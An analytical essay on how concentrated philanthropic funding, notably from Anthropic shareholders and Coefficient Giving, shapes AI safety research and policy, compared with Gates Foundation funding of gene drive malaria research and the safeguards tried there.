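In October 2026 The Stanford Review accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown in AI. It said a network of charities, advocacy groups and political committees had used the Hugging Face breach for this purpose.

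- Two congressmen introduced AI bills on 23 July, two days after what the newspaper gives as the date of disclosure. Anthropic is the largest contributor to one of them, Jay Obernolte, and the second largest to the other, Ted Lieu.
- On 28 July, 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. One of Guidelight's leaders had been a director at Longview Philanthropy and advises an institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Encode's donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.
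- The authors of the METR and Redwood report had held jobs at organisations with the same donors. Several people at METR and Redwood had accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, and some had personal ties to others in the movement.
- In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted it. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. One belonged to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel.
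- Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies and the government to limit the pace of development together.

Some of this does show planning. Guidelight and Encode openly supported the letter, and Coxon must have spoken to the Journal before he posted, as people who want attention for a resignation often do. Calvin may have known in advance too, though 15 minutes is long enough to see a newspaper story and look up the person in it.

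The shared donors are much weaker evidence. In a field where a few funders pay for most of the independent work, almost any group of organisations will have donors in common, whether or not anyone coordinated them. If 80% of AI safety organisations had such a tie (an invented figure), four chosen at random would all have one 41% of the time. The newspaper would have needed to show that organisations outside the campaign had fewer such ties. It would also have needed to account for the 1,300 people who signed the letter, since AI companies pay their salaries.

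The Gene Drive Files recorded the planning itself, whereas The Stanford Review cites no message, budget or grant condition in which a donor asked anyone to campaign. Its evidence makes it likely that some advocates coordinated, but does not show that funders directed them.

Other facts fit poorly with the idea of a single network. Calvin has publicly attacked Anthropic over a draft bill that would override parts of state law, and Amodei answered him at length, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Coxon had little to gain financially. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares there had vested, and still owns shares in OpenAI. A slowdown could make those shares less valuable. When the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich asked why he had kept them, Coxon said he liked the money.

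Bill Gates, a donor The Stanford Review does not count in the network, also called for slower AI growth, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026). He isn't a complete outsider, because Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with his foundation.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz answers a related charge, that AI companies spread fear as marketing or to capture regulators. He points out that the companies discourage employees from discussing extinction risk, and that some employees resign so they can speak about it. This counts against the idea that the companies invented the fear. But a company might want its chief executive to discuss the danger and everyone else to stay quiet, and the argument doesn't address what donors want.

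### The donors' shares in Anthropic

In November 2025 Forbes India valued the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz had bought in 2021 at about $500 million. He and Tuna had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle early in 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna put it. Neither they nor their foundation owned shares in OpenAI, although the foundation had given OpenAI money in 2017.

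The stake may now be worth far more. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that Forbes later estimated it was at most 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% comes to $7.7 billion, more than the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed in its history. At February's valuation of $380 billion, the same share would have been worth $3 billion. The true figure could be much lower, and outsiders can't easily check it. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but does not mention Anthropic by name.

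Moving the shares removed the prospect of personal profit, as Moskovitz emphasises, but the donors still have an interest in the share price because a higher price gives them more to donate. If the stake is as large as 0.8%, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost their philanthropy $77 million, about twice the grant to Redwood. An honest donor can ignore that, but a grantee deciding whether to publish something damaging about Anthropic may wonder whether the donors will.

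It is less clear which policies a stake in Anthropic would lead a donor to favour. A general slowdown might delay the company's profits. A licensing rule might protect them by keeping competitors out, and frightening reports about AI might even make the technology look more valuable. The financial interest is real, but nobody can infer from it why a donor made a particular grant.

In a post that had nearly 5 million views, the Substack writer Kevin Bass argued that money from the Anthropic stake supports METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, so Anthropic's supposedly independent evaluator depends on Anthropic's shareholders. Protos reported the claim without checking it. The claimed funding of METR is the weak part of the argument, because METR names neither organisation as a donor. Berger replied that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving, which is a narrow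 answer given that Good Ventures supplies most of the money Coefficient Giving directs.

Bass's point about journalism is better supported. The Tarbell Center supports reporting on AI and publishes Transformer, one of the outlets that cover this subject most closely. It acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors have no control over its reporting.

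### The pledge of future shares

Coefficient Giving invests in some companies that do AI safety and biosecurity work. On 26 October 2026 it promised that it would normally donate any future equity from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The purpose, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), is to keep the grantmaker's AI policy work "credibly independent". By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies that Coefficient Giving funds.

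The pledge goes further than Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of their Anthropic shares, because the shares it covers will leave the donors' control altogether. But it applies to equity that Coefficient Giving receives from its own investments after the pledge. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic himself five years earlier, so the pledge's wording does not clearly cover the holding that caused most of the suspicion.

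The choice of charity means Coefficient Giving could still gain from the donated shares. Two months earlier, it had given the same charity its largest grant ever, $212 million (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If it plans to give $200 million again and the shares bring the charity $50 million, it could cut its own grant to $150 million and spend the difference on something else. This won't happen if the charity can use both sums in full. For now it probably can, since it says it has room for $4 billion to $5 billion of new money over six years.

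### The expected wave of giving

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, predicted a "third wave of American philanthropy". She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would amount to $37 billion, which Berger rounded to about $40 billion. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of what Americans already give each year. Coefficient Giving expected to give about $2 billion in 2026.

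The assumption that donors will give a tenth each year matters as much as the $370 billion. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion with Berger, Reich said that even rich people who take up philanthropy have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. American private foundations must pay out 5%. The table shows how much donors would give at these rates, and what would remain if AI share prices halved.

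| Share given each year | Where the rate comes from | From $370 billion | If share prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Reich's upper figure for past waves of wealth | $5.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 5% | Legal minimum for private foundations | $18.5 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 10% | Ransohoff's estimate | $37 billion | $18.5 billion |

Reich expects many new donors to use donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. The firms that manage these funds earn fees on the money that stays in them. Berger replied that the funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich accepted a figure close to that but said nobody publishes payout rates for individual funds, so a few donors who give quickly could raise the average while many give nothing.

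Reich also said the estimate could be too low, because people who believe AI will transform the world within ten years have little reason to save their money. Ransohoff herself thought annual giving could approach $100 billion if share prices doubled and donors gave faster.

Berger said in the same conversation that both the valuations and the speed of giving were highly uncertain. His organisation stands to advise some of these donors, so a modest forecast goes against its interest, which makes it a little more believable. (Coefficient Giving also funds Asterisk, the magazine that hosted the discussion.)

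By the end of November 2026, most of this money had been promised but not yet given. Anthropic had let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February, and it planned to list on the stock market in November. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the company's filings pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. That would be about $48 billion at the May valuation.

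Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. By May, they would have been worth about $96 billion if the founders still owned the same percentage of the company.

The forecast has already led one existing donor to spend faster. On 30 November Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures committed another $3.5 billion to charities that GiveWell recommends, including $2 billion for malaria. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explained that they were speeding up because they expected much more money for such programmes in the coming years. The AI boom is therefore already increasing funding for programmes such as bed nets, before most of the new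 donors have given anything.

### Whether more shareholders means less concentration

A few hundred new donors would make AI safety funding far less concentrated by the usual index. It is harder to say whether they would make it less dependent on AI companies, because donors with different opinions could still own shares in the same companies.

Their income would certainly move together. Suppose that 100 donors each supply 1% of a field's money, and that the correlation between any two of their budgets is 0.9 because they all own shares in one company. By the earlier formula for donors who move together, h + r(1 − h), the variance of the field's income, as a share of what it would be with a single donor, is

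0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.90.

The index has fallen by 99%, but the variance has fallen by only 10%.

The same 100 donors could still be a great help to an applicant with an unusual idea if they make up their own minds. If each of them independently has a 5% chance of funding it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If they all follow one adviser, the chance falls to 5%.

Reich thinks many of these donors will want an adviser, and that they should. In his experience, wealthy people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be effective, finished within their lifetimes and run without a large staff, but they can usually have only two of the three. An organisation like Coefficient Giving can provide all three by doing the work for many donors. Berger expects some deference, but "well under 50 percent". He said the OpenAI Foundation controls roughly half of the money and won't defer to anyone.

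On those terms the field would still be fairly concentrated. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation decides where 50% of the money goes, Coefficient Giving advises on 20%, and thousands of people decide on the rest. The index would be a little over 50² + 20² = 2,900, the same as for 3.4 equal donors. That is better than having one main funder, but the largest funder would be a foundation that owns part of an AI company.

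Anthropic's employees may also agree with one another without any adviser. Transformer reports that nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. But they are a small part of the company, and employees who attend conferences may not hold the most shares.

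The new donors' interests are most alike when the subject is their own company. A hundred Anthropic shareholders might disagree about everything from biosecurity to shrimp welfare, but all of them would lose money if an investigator found something that frightened investors. They would act as many separate donors when considering most research, but more like a single donor when asked to fund an investigation of Anthropic. An applicant with a 5% chance of funding from each may therefore find that all hundred refuse for the same reason.

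METR's rule against gifts from the companies' employees addresses this directly, but it excludes what may soon be the field's richest group of donors. The rule does not clearly cover someone who has resigned and kept their shares. An employee's money could also reach METR through a pooled fund if the employee did not direct it there. If enough rich employees leave or give through intermediaries, METR will have to decide whether it objects to donors working for the companies or to their owning shares in them.

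### Too few places for political money

New donors can also leave a field concentrated if they all give to the same recipients. In *The Flood*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht thinks this is about to happen in Washington, where he counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, with much the same tactics. When Anthropic wanted to spend money on politics, he writes, it had few established groups with experienced leaders to choose from. The first groups to get money build connections and a record of success, which help them raise more.

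Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strongest state laws on advanced AI into federal law and given more money to the government's AI standards centre. In return, it would have overridden many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to the political group Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft and admits this colours his view. He argues that a politician who cared about AI safety but would accept such a bargain had no organisation to turn to, though he does not claim the groups were wrong to oppose the draft.

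The episode also complicates The Stanford Review's story. The newspaper itself reports that Anthropic is Public First's main funder and Obernolte's largest contributor, so groups close to one recipient of Anthropic's money were fighting a bill that another recipient had helped write.

Leicht fears that if nobody starts new organisations, donors may pour money into the existing groups until the spending provokes a backlash, or they may look at the choices and keep their money. Such a backlash has a precedent, since Horizon's fellows drew attacks on a much smaller budget. He proposes a wider range of groups that could speak to both parties and to donors with different views. This would also make it harder to mistake one funder's preferences for those of the whole field. But it might not reduce suspicion of the money, because opponents who already see a network would see the new groups as part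 of it.

Large grants to single recipients can have the same effect as a shortage of recipients. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times what it gave Redwood, and equal to nearly half of everything Open Philanthropy had granted for AI safety up to 2023. A recipient that starts with that much money can hire many of the people rival groups would need.

### If AI share prices fall

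TNW argues that scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If the companies' shares fall, the budget for scrutiny will shrink just when TNW expects the need for it to grow.

A fall in AI companies' share prices could increase or reduce the need for outside scrutiny, depending on its cause. If investors sold because the technology had stopped improving, there would be less to investigate, and a smaller budget might do little harm. If the cause was a serious accident, the field would lose income just when governments and the public most wanted an explanation. A company short of cash might also cut its own safety staff, leaving outsiders with more to do.

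An investigator could even cause a fall in donors' wealth. Suppose an accurate report on Anthropic cut the company's share price by 20%. On Ransohoff's assumptions, if the OpenAI Foundation's half of the money were unaffected, donors with Anthropic shares would have $37 billion less to give away in total and about $3.7 billion less each year. That would matter to every other charity that relies on the same donors, even if nobody punished the investigator.

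The damage would depend on how much of their AI stock the donors had already sold, because money moved into cash or a broad mix of investments would not fall with AI shares. This gives donor-advised funds a use that Reich's criticism leaves out. A fund that sold its AI shares and held the proceeds for five years would do no good in the meantime, but it would still have the money after a crash, unlike a donor who had kept the shares in the hope of giving more later.

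Moskovitz and Tuna's older wealth would only partly protect groups like Redwood in a crash. In late 2025 Forbes India estimated that Moskovitz held about $11 billion and Good Ventures another $10 billion, mostly from Facebook. That is enough to fund Redwood at the present rate for centuries, if the 2025 grant covers a year or two. But Facebook's owner, Meta, is also spending heavily on AI, and the couple have promised billions for malaria. In a crash they would have to decide which commitments to keep, and groups like Redwood would have few other funders to ask.

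## Which problems of legitimacy and capture carry over to AI safety

Redwood and Target Malaria both depend on a few donors, but Target Malaria builds the technology that its donors hope governments will approve, while Redwood looks for dangers in technology that companies build with their own money. Differences like this determine which problems of gene drive funding also arise in AI safety. Any conclusion about which problems carry over is largely an inference from the separate cases.

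### Who pays and who can refuse

Gene drives against malaria have attracted little commercial money. Companies had little reason to invest, so donors and government agencies paid for the technology and for much of the research on its risks. Target Malaria describes itself as a not-for-profit consortium in *Stakeholder engagement in the development of genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control*, an account of its ten years of work in Mali. Nissen, Buelow and colleagues report a similar public-good ethos in conservation in *Engagement for genetic modification technologies in conservation*, though some critics fear that it will open the way for agribusiness.

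AI companies pay for their own technology and far outspend the donors on lobbying. Campos and Schiff add that only the largest companies have the data, computing infrastructure and wages to attract the best researchers. A single large donor may therefore act as a counterweight. Suppose a legislature hears from 100 experts on AI, of whom companies employ 90 and one donor pays the other 10. Replacing that donor with ten smaller ones might make the 10 experts more varied, but the companies would still employ 90. In gene drives, by contrast, the dominant donor backs the developers, and the opposing campaigners probably have much less money.

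Philanthropic funding can counterbalance the AI companies only if it supports different positions from theirs. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and the president of RAND both recommended licences for advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had given RAND's president millions of dollars to spend at his discretion. Campos and Schiff point out that the people who build AI and the people who try to prevent its harms move in the same social circles, as if environmental activists were close friends with oil executives. They think these ties may limit funding for work that the industry's leaders would find too hostile. Even if a donor opposed the companies on every issue, that would not mean it represented the public.

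The fields also differ in who can stop a release. *Situating the social sciences in responsible innovation in the global south* (Ledingham, Opesen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a field trial of gene drive mosquitoes in Uganda would probably need approval from the environmental authority, two biosafety committees and a national bioethics committee. An open release would also need a new law, and President Museveni had twice sent the bill back to parliament. An AI company can usually release a model without government approval.

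A stalled debate keeps gene drive mosquitoes in the laboratory, but it lets AI companies keep releasing models. Gene drive donors want governments to let the work go ahead, while AI safety donors mostly want rules that could restrict companies. A captured regulator in Uganda might approve a dangerous mosquito. In AI there is often no regulator with the power to approve anything, so donors and companies compete over whether to create one and what it should be able to require.

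A government's power to refuse does not protect people if someone else manipulates that government. Kupferschmidt reported that a disinformation campaign preceded the raid on Target Malaria's laboratories in Burkina Faso, and that the government cited a lack of public support. T-Invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the campaign was coordinated from Russia, and also blames anti-Western feeling and local activists. If either account is right, the outside influences on the decision included both money from American donors and false claims spread by opponents, who published no grant records.

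### Agenda capture

Agenda capture carries over almost unchanged. The Gates Foundation's goal of eradicating malaria drew research towards a vaccine that would block transmission. In AI safety, Open Philanthropy paid to train young researchers, run conferences, support academics and start new organisations. Campos and Schiff think this funding let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" throughout the field.

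AI safety may be even more exposed to a main donor's choices than malaria research because it is younger. Malaria researchers can at least compare two treatments in a trial. Campos and Schiff report that AI safety researchers disagree about which problems matter most, and that at most a few dozen people work on some of the approaches considered promising. If the main donor ignores one of these approaches, the work may end before anyone finds out whether it was any good.

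Donors have much less influence over what researchers inside AI companies study. Capture by donors is therefore most serious for research that no company wants to pay for, including critical studies of the companies themselves.

### One funder for promotion and assessment

In Uganda, the Gates Foundation supports almost every part of the gene drive process. It is the main funder of Target Malaria. *Talking About Gene Drive in Uganda* (Hartley, Stelmach and colleagues, 2024) names four bodies that prepare African countries for the technology or organise debate about it: the African Union, its development agency and two policy institutes. All four also receive money from the foundation, which the paper says raises "legitimate concerns about conflicts of interest". The paper does not show that the money changed what any of the four did, and a body as large as the African Union is presumably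 less dependent on one donor than a small institute is.

No AI safety donor has a comparable position. Apart from Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI and the Anthropic stake, the field's main donors have contributed little funding to advanced models, and the companies do their own promotion. The nearest equivalent to the Ugandan arrangement is an AI company that builds a model, tests it for dangers and lobbies over the rules that will apply to it.

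But a donor can pay both to promote a policy and to assess it. Suppose one donor funds the think tank that proposes limits on chip exports, the expert who tells Congress the limits would work, the fellow in the office that drafts them and the journalist who reports on the debate. A senator who wanted a second opinion might have to choose between people with the same donor and people who work for chip companies. Open Philanthropy has funded all four kinds of work, though nobody has shown that it coordinated them to support a single bill.

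The problem therefore carries over in part. AI safety donors can fund both work on a law and the assessment of that law, although they rarely do the same for a technology.

### Undisclosed coordination of experts

Emerging Ag's method would work just as well in AI policy. Governments also hold consultations and hearings on AI, and if a public relations firm quietly briefed a few dozen experts, they could appear to have reached their views independently.

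Nobody has published similar emails from an AI safety donor. The closest known case is the licensing proposal that Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated privately, and there is no evidence that a donor asked him to send it.

But the lack of such emails tells an observer very little. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that donors have or have not secretly coordinated experts on AI, and that such coordination would become public 20% of the time. If nothing has come out, the probability that it happened falls only from 50% to

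(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

The 20% figure is invented, but the true figure could well be low, since much AI policy work isn't subject to public records laws. Undisclosed coordination is also a risk in AI safety, but it would be unfair to treat it as an established fact there.

### Donor-paid staff near regulators

The problem of donors' influence on regulators carries over to AI safety, where donor-funded groups have closer access to policymakers but a milder conflict of interest. Target Malaria used donors' money to run courses for regulators who might later rule on its applications. Horizon's fellows work inside the offices that write and administer AI policy, but they do not decide whether their donor may sell a product.

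Donors had room to gain influence in both places because the state was short of experts. A Malian regulator interviewed for Ledingham and colleagues' study said that ministers changed three times whenever he tried to introduce a decree. A Target Malaria scientist said Mali had the buildings and institutions it needed, but the people in them kept changing.

*Experimenting with co-development* (Hartley, Ledingham and colleagues, 2021), which drew on 34 interviews with researchers and others in Britain and Mali, found that Mali's instability also made it easier for the developers to take on work that normally belongs to the state, such as developing regulation. The United States is far richer and more stable, but Congress abolished its own technology office and now borrows experts whom donors pay. Congress has less excuse for this dependence than Mali does and could end it more easily, because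 it can afford to hire the experts itself.

### Dependence of grantees

Dependence on donors carries over too, but it affects organisations more than individuals. An AI safety researcher who loses a grant can often take a better-paid job at a company, an option few mosquito biologists have. An organisation such as METR, which refuses company money to protect its independence, cannot turn to companies when it loses a donor.

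The wages AI companies pay give researchers some protection from donors' influence, but only if they are willing to join the industry they study. Those who refuse on principle may be the critics the public most wants to hear, and they have the fewest alternatives to donor funding.

A donor can also harm its grantees without trying to influence them. Campos and Schiff cite the scandal around Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, as an example of the risks of relying on a few rich people. Nobody has established whether relying on a few donors makes experts in gene drive research or AI safety hide their doubts.

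### Absence of the people affected

African participation in gene drive research looks stronger in official guidance than in studies of what people know about the technology. Hartley, Stelmach and colleagues searched six English-language Ugandan news outlets, interviewed ten experts and held discussions with twelve secondary school teachers. They found that the public wanted to know more about gene drives but had little information, and that most discussion took place among elites. The search may have missed some coverage because it left out newspapers in local languages. But teachers are better educated than most Ugandans, so if they lacked information, villagers probably had even less.

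Even people with a professional interest often know little about gene drives. *Perspectives of African stakeholders on gene drives for malaria control and elimination* reports a survey of 180 officials, researchers, journalists and advocates in 25 African countries. About 77% of respondents had heard of gene drive mosquitoes, but only 28% understood their main features and potential.

*Transformation and slippage in co-production ambitions for global technology development*, by Ledingham and Hartley, examines nine guidance documents that funders, developers and supporters of gene drives wrote between 2014 and 2019. These groups promised "co-development", in which researchers, African partners and local communities would shape the technology together, but then often described local people as an audience to inform or a source of consent. They credited non-experts with "perspectives" rather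 than knowledge, and expected non-experts to help decide whether to use a gene drive but not how to design it.

Ledingham and Hartley attribute this partly to two hierarchies of knowledge, one that places experts above the public and another, among experts, that places natural scientists above social scientists and practitioners. They also cite African scientists who say that the views of Northern experts count for more than their own.

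The guidance includes an example of what such rankings can miss. In Cairns, Australia, scientists planned to release mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium they hoped would help control disease. Discussions with residents, who didn't need to understand microbiology to contribute, raised new questions that the project ought to research, including whether mosquitoes could pass the bacterium to people through their saliva.

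Ledingham and Hartley's finding that a narrow group of funders and developers sets the terms of collaboration is partly a result of their method. They chose documents by people in that group and excluded others, such as a report from the Sustainability Council of New Zealand. Their analysis is good evidence of how proponents describe participation, but it can't show what happened in village meetings.

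Ledingham and colleagues analysed 35 interviews from Mali and Uganda and found that interviewees mostly expected social scientists to win acceptance for gene drives. One Malian ethics expert called anthropologists the "spies of medicine". But others wanted social scientists to help identify harms, and a Ugandan legal expert said the technology raised questions of human rights as well as science.

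In the study of Mali, Hartley and colleagues concluded that co-development had opened up some decisions that experts used to make alone, but mainly served to manage the project and help it reach field trials. Nissen and colleagues found a similar pattern across 76 papers on engagement. They also cite an analysis of 28 engagement activities in which it was hard to tell who had taken part and what they had done, even where formal records existed.

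The gene drive community's public engagement is still serious by the standards of new technologies, and no AI company spends ten years talking to villagers before it releases a model. In their study of Uganda, Hartley and colleagues call this engagement exemplary in many ways.

AI safety also has a hierarchy of experts. According to Campos and Schiff, the field's founders treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem, which left less for the public to do than in the environmental or animal welfare movements. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an automated system may know something useful about how AI fails, but a field that looks mainly for mathematical and engineering solutions offers them no obvious role.

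The people affected by AI are also much harder to identify. The residents near a mosquito release live in particular villages, and a team can visit them. Advanced AI could affect nearly everyone, so no village meeting could represent all those at risk. Most people outside the United States can't vote for the Congress that could regulate the largest American AI companies. Gene drive projects may fail to give a known community a real say, and decisions about AI extend that problem to people in almost every country.

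| Problem | In gene drives | In AI safety | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda capture | The donor's goals shape malaria research | The main donor shapes independent research, but has less influence inside companies | Carries over |
| One funder for promotion and assessment | Gates money supports the developer, regulatory work and public debate | Donors can fund a policy and its assessment, but rarely fund the technology | In part |
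| Undisclosed coordination | Emails released under public records laws document it | It would be easy to do, but no comparable evidence exists | In part, as a risk |
| Donor-paid staff near regulators | The applicant trained regulators | Fellows work inside government offices | Carries over |
| Dependence of grantees | Researchers have few other funders | Individuals can join companies, but independent groups cannot take their money | Carries over, mainly for organisations |
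| Absence of the people affected | Residents often lack information and influence | Nearly everyone is affected and few have a say | Carries over, on a larger scale |

### Private power or personal giving

How much these problems matter depends partly on what gives a rich person the right to spend money on public questions. Rob Reich and Alexander Berger debated this in their July 2026 conversation in Asterisk.

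Reich defines large-scale philanthropy as the use of private wealth for public influence, a form of power that deserves scrutiny rather than gratitude in a democracy. He doesn't want to abolish it. Donors can pay for long experiments that neither politicians nor companies would risk, collect evidence on what works, and then ask the public, usually through a legislature, to adopt it. He calls this an "audition" for legitimacy. He warns that the danger to democracy grows as donors try to change policy more directly, but he accepts such work if elected representatives make the final decision.

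Berger sees a large gift as much the same as a small one, because in both cases people spend their own money on their own idea of a better world. He thinks that asking them to justify every gift to the public leaves too little room for personal freedom. He also argues that governments and markets neglect many people who need help. For example, children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine don't vote in American elections and can't offer drug companies enough money to develop one.

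Reich answered the argument from freedom by describing how Bill Gates watched a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decided to try the curriculum in the United States. Reich said he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but he doesn't have Gates's money. He asked why a donor's personal expression should come with tax subsidies and so little accountability. The question is awkward for Berger, who had said earlier that American tax rules on donations create "plutocratic biases". If taxpayers bear part of the cost of a gift, it isn't entirely a private matter.

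Berger's argument about neglected people is a strong reason to fund gene drive research, because families at risk of malaria have little influence over American budgets or drug companies. But these families have their own governments, and American neglect doesn't give anyone the right to make decisions for people in Uganda. Being free to give money away also doesn't entitle anyone to release a mosquito that the neighbours can't refuse.

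Reich's test is harder to apply to gene drives, as he more or less admitted. His theory assumes a democratic state, and he said his framework is "not immediately portable" to giving across borders because there is no world government to approve it. Target Malaria did submit its work to national authorities, but a military government stopped it in Burkina Faso. Reich still thinks lasting solutions require support from the country's own state. Without that support, he considers humanitarian giving a worthwhile second best.

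Reich's theory fits AI safety better than it fits gene drives because most of the donors, companies and lawmakers in the AI cases are American. Research into how to test advanced models is the kind of experiment he favours, and a public agency could take it over if it worked. Paying for think tanks and congressional fellows comes closer to what he fears. Congress still has to vote on any bill, but in both fields donors have helped to educate the people who judge whether to adopt the experiments they fund. Horizon and Target Malaria's courses, which neither man discussed, weaken the safeguard Reich relies on.

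Berger's case for AI safety is strongest when it concerns people who can't vote on AI, including foreigners and future generations. He argued similarly about housing, where the people who would move into new homes can't vote in the city because they don't live there yet. His case for AI safety is weaker for living Americans, who can vote and most of whom already see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Donors may help those voters organise, but can't claim that elections give these voters no voice. A donor who speaks for people in the distant future has to guess what will help them. Reich said that much of the thinking about events 300 years away is "guesswork".

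Berger's argument is stronger for research that other people can use or ignore, while Reich's is stronger for money meant to shape rules that everyone must obey. Many donors in gene drives and AI safety fund both research and policy work, so a good defence of the research they fund doesn't automatically apply to their policy work.

### Does it matter who paid?

A defender of the donors could object, correctly as a point of logic, that a claim doesn't become false because of who paid for it. Among the trials of malaria treatment in infants, for example, those with Gates money did not report better results on average than those without it.

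Research on participation offers another example. The Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy were among the sponsors of *Knowledge engagement in gene drive research for malaria control* (Hartley, Thizy and colleagues, 2019), and some of its co-authors worked on Target Malaria. Yet the paper reports, inconveniently for the project, that it was "not yet clear" how researchers used local knowledge or whether their teams were open to a range of outcomes.

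The harsher study of Mali, which concluded that co-development mainly served to manage the project, appeared two years later with the same lead author and the British Academy as its only listed sponsor. Comparing the two papers doesn't show whether the donors' money softened the 2019 one, because the research in Mali was still under way in 2019 and the list of authors later changed.

The better reply to the defender is that donors influence which claims researchers make. Nissen and colleagues quote two scholars who say that the people "most aggressively advancing the research" in genetic modification also shaped the questions asked. Suppose honest answers to 20 important questions about a technology would favour it on 10 and count against it on 10. If donors pay for answers to eight of the favourable questions and two of the unfavourable ones, every published finding may be true, yet 80%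 will favour the technology.

To show that this has happened, critics need to identify questions that nobody has funded research to answer. Ledingham and colleagues report that social scientists, regulators and others listed such questions at a 2021 workshop in Uganda. The participants wanted to know whether gene drives would be good value for money, how prepared the country was for unintended consequences, how whistleblowers could raise concerns, what forms of consent would be appropriate and what would happen if someone patented the mosquitoes. They also asked for social science independent of the technology's Northern funders. Members of Target Malaria attended too, so the list did not come only from opponents.

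Selection can also affect the critics' evidence. Social scientists who specialise in inequality are likely to look for it, and their sponsors presumably expect them to. Their findings about Uganda or Mali may still be right, but a reader would also want to know about villages where consultation changed a project's plans.

In AI safety, a donor who pays mostly for studies of catastrophe will get more evidence of danger than of safety, even if every researcher is honest. Companies have the opposite incentive when they choose what to study and publish. Reading research funded by both helps, but it won't reveal problems that neither wants to examine, such as an everyday harm that falls outside the donor's interest in catastrophe and would embarrass the company.

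The source of funding matters less when other people can check the result. If a Redwood researcher reports that a model evades a particular safeguard, another team with access to the model can repeat the test. Nobody can test in this way whether AI will cause human extinction, so governments have to rely more on experts' judgement. A donor who helped decide who became an expert has influenced that judgement, even if every expert answers honestly.

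## Which safeguards from gene drives would work for AI safety

Rules can limit how a donor uses money in the future, though they can't undo past choices about whose careers to support. People who fund, study and regulate gene drives have tried several kinds of rules since 2015. They designed them for gene drives in mosquitoes and mice, so any judgment about whether the same rules would work for AI safety is mostly inference.

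### Disclosure of money and interests

*Core commitments for field trials of gene drive organisms* (Long, Alphey and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve commitments for the first field trials. Its 44 authors included developers, ecologists, ethicists and social scientists, among them Sarah Hartley, who has criticised the field's treatment of African communities. They promised to publish data on safety and effectiveness, to agree with local partners on what counts as safe, and to decide before a trial what would trigger countermeasures.

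The article's only sentence on funding says that transparency about it "is encouraged", and the twelve commitments do not include it. The article is firmer about a public registry of gene drive projects, which it promises to work towards. It acknowledges that regulators could not enforce any of these promises, and the same is true of the sponsors' own *Principles for gene drive research*. The commitments also cover only drives that cannot spread indefinitely, or self-spreading drives in isolated places such as remote islands. They do not cover a self-spreading mosquito on the African mainland, which probably has the most to offer against malaria.

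The article itself shows how little "encouraged" can mean. DARPA's Safe Genes programme supported it, according to *Scientists Set a Path for Field Trials of Gene Drive Organisms* (Aguilera, 2020), a news item from the senior author's university. The article mentions DARPA only to explain that the authors' views are not necessarily the agency's, and it refers readers to an online supplement for further disclosures. One co-author, Cinnamon Bloss, conceded that the group had "a largely North American viewpoint". Anyone who shared the commitments could sign them, but ten of the 13 signatories listed in GeneConvene's *Supporters* also co-wrote the article.

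The registry has not got much further. *Exploring the value of a global gene drive project registry* (Taitingfong, Triplett and Vásquez, 2023) reports on a December 2020 workshop of 70 people from 14 countries. Participants thought that a registry for communities and governments should name each project's funders and declare shares, patents and other financial interests, but they disagreed about when developers should register. Early registration might alarm the public about projects that never go ahead, while late registration would make developers seem to have been hiding something. Trade secrets were another obstacle. Nobody knew who would host the registry, check the entries or pay for it, and Taitingfong and colleagues warned that it might offer only a "veneer" of transparency.

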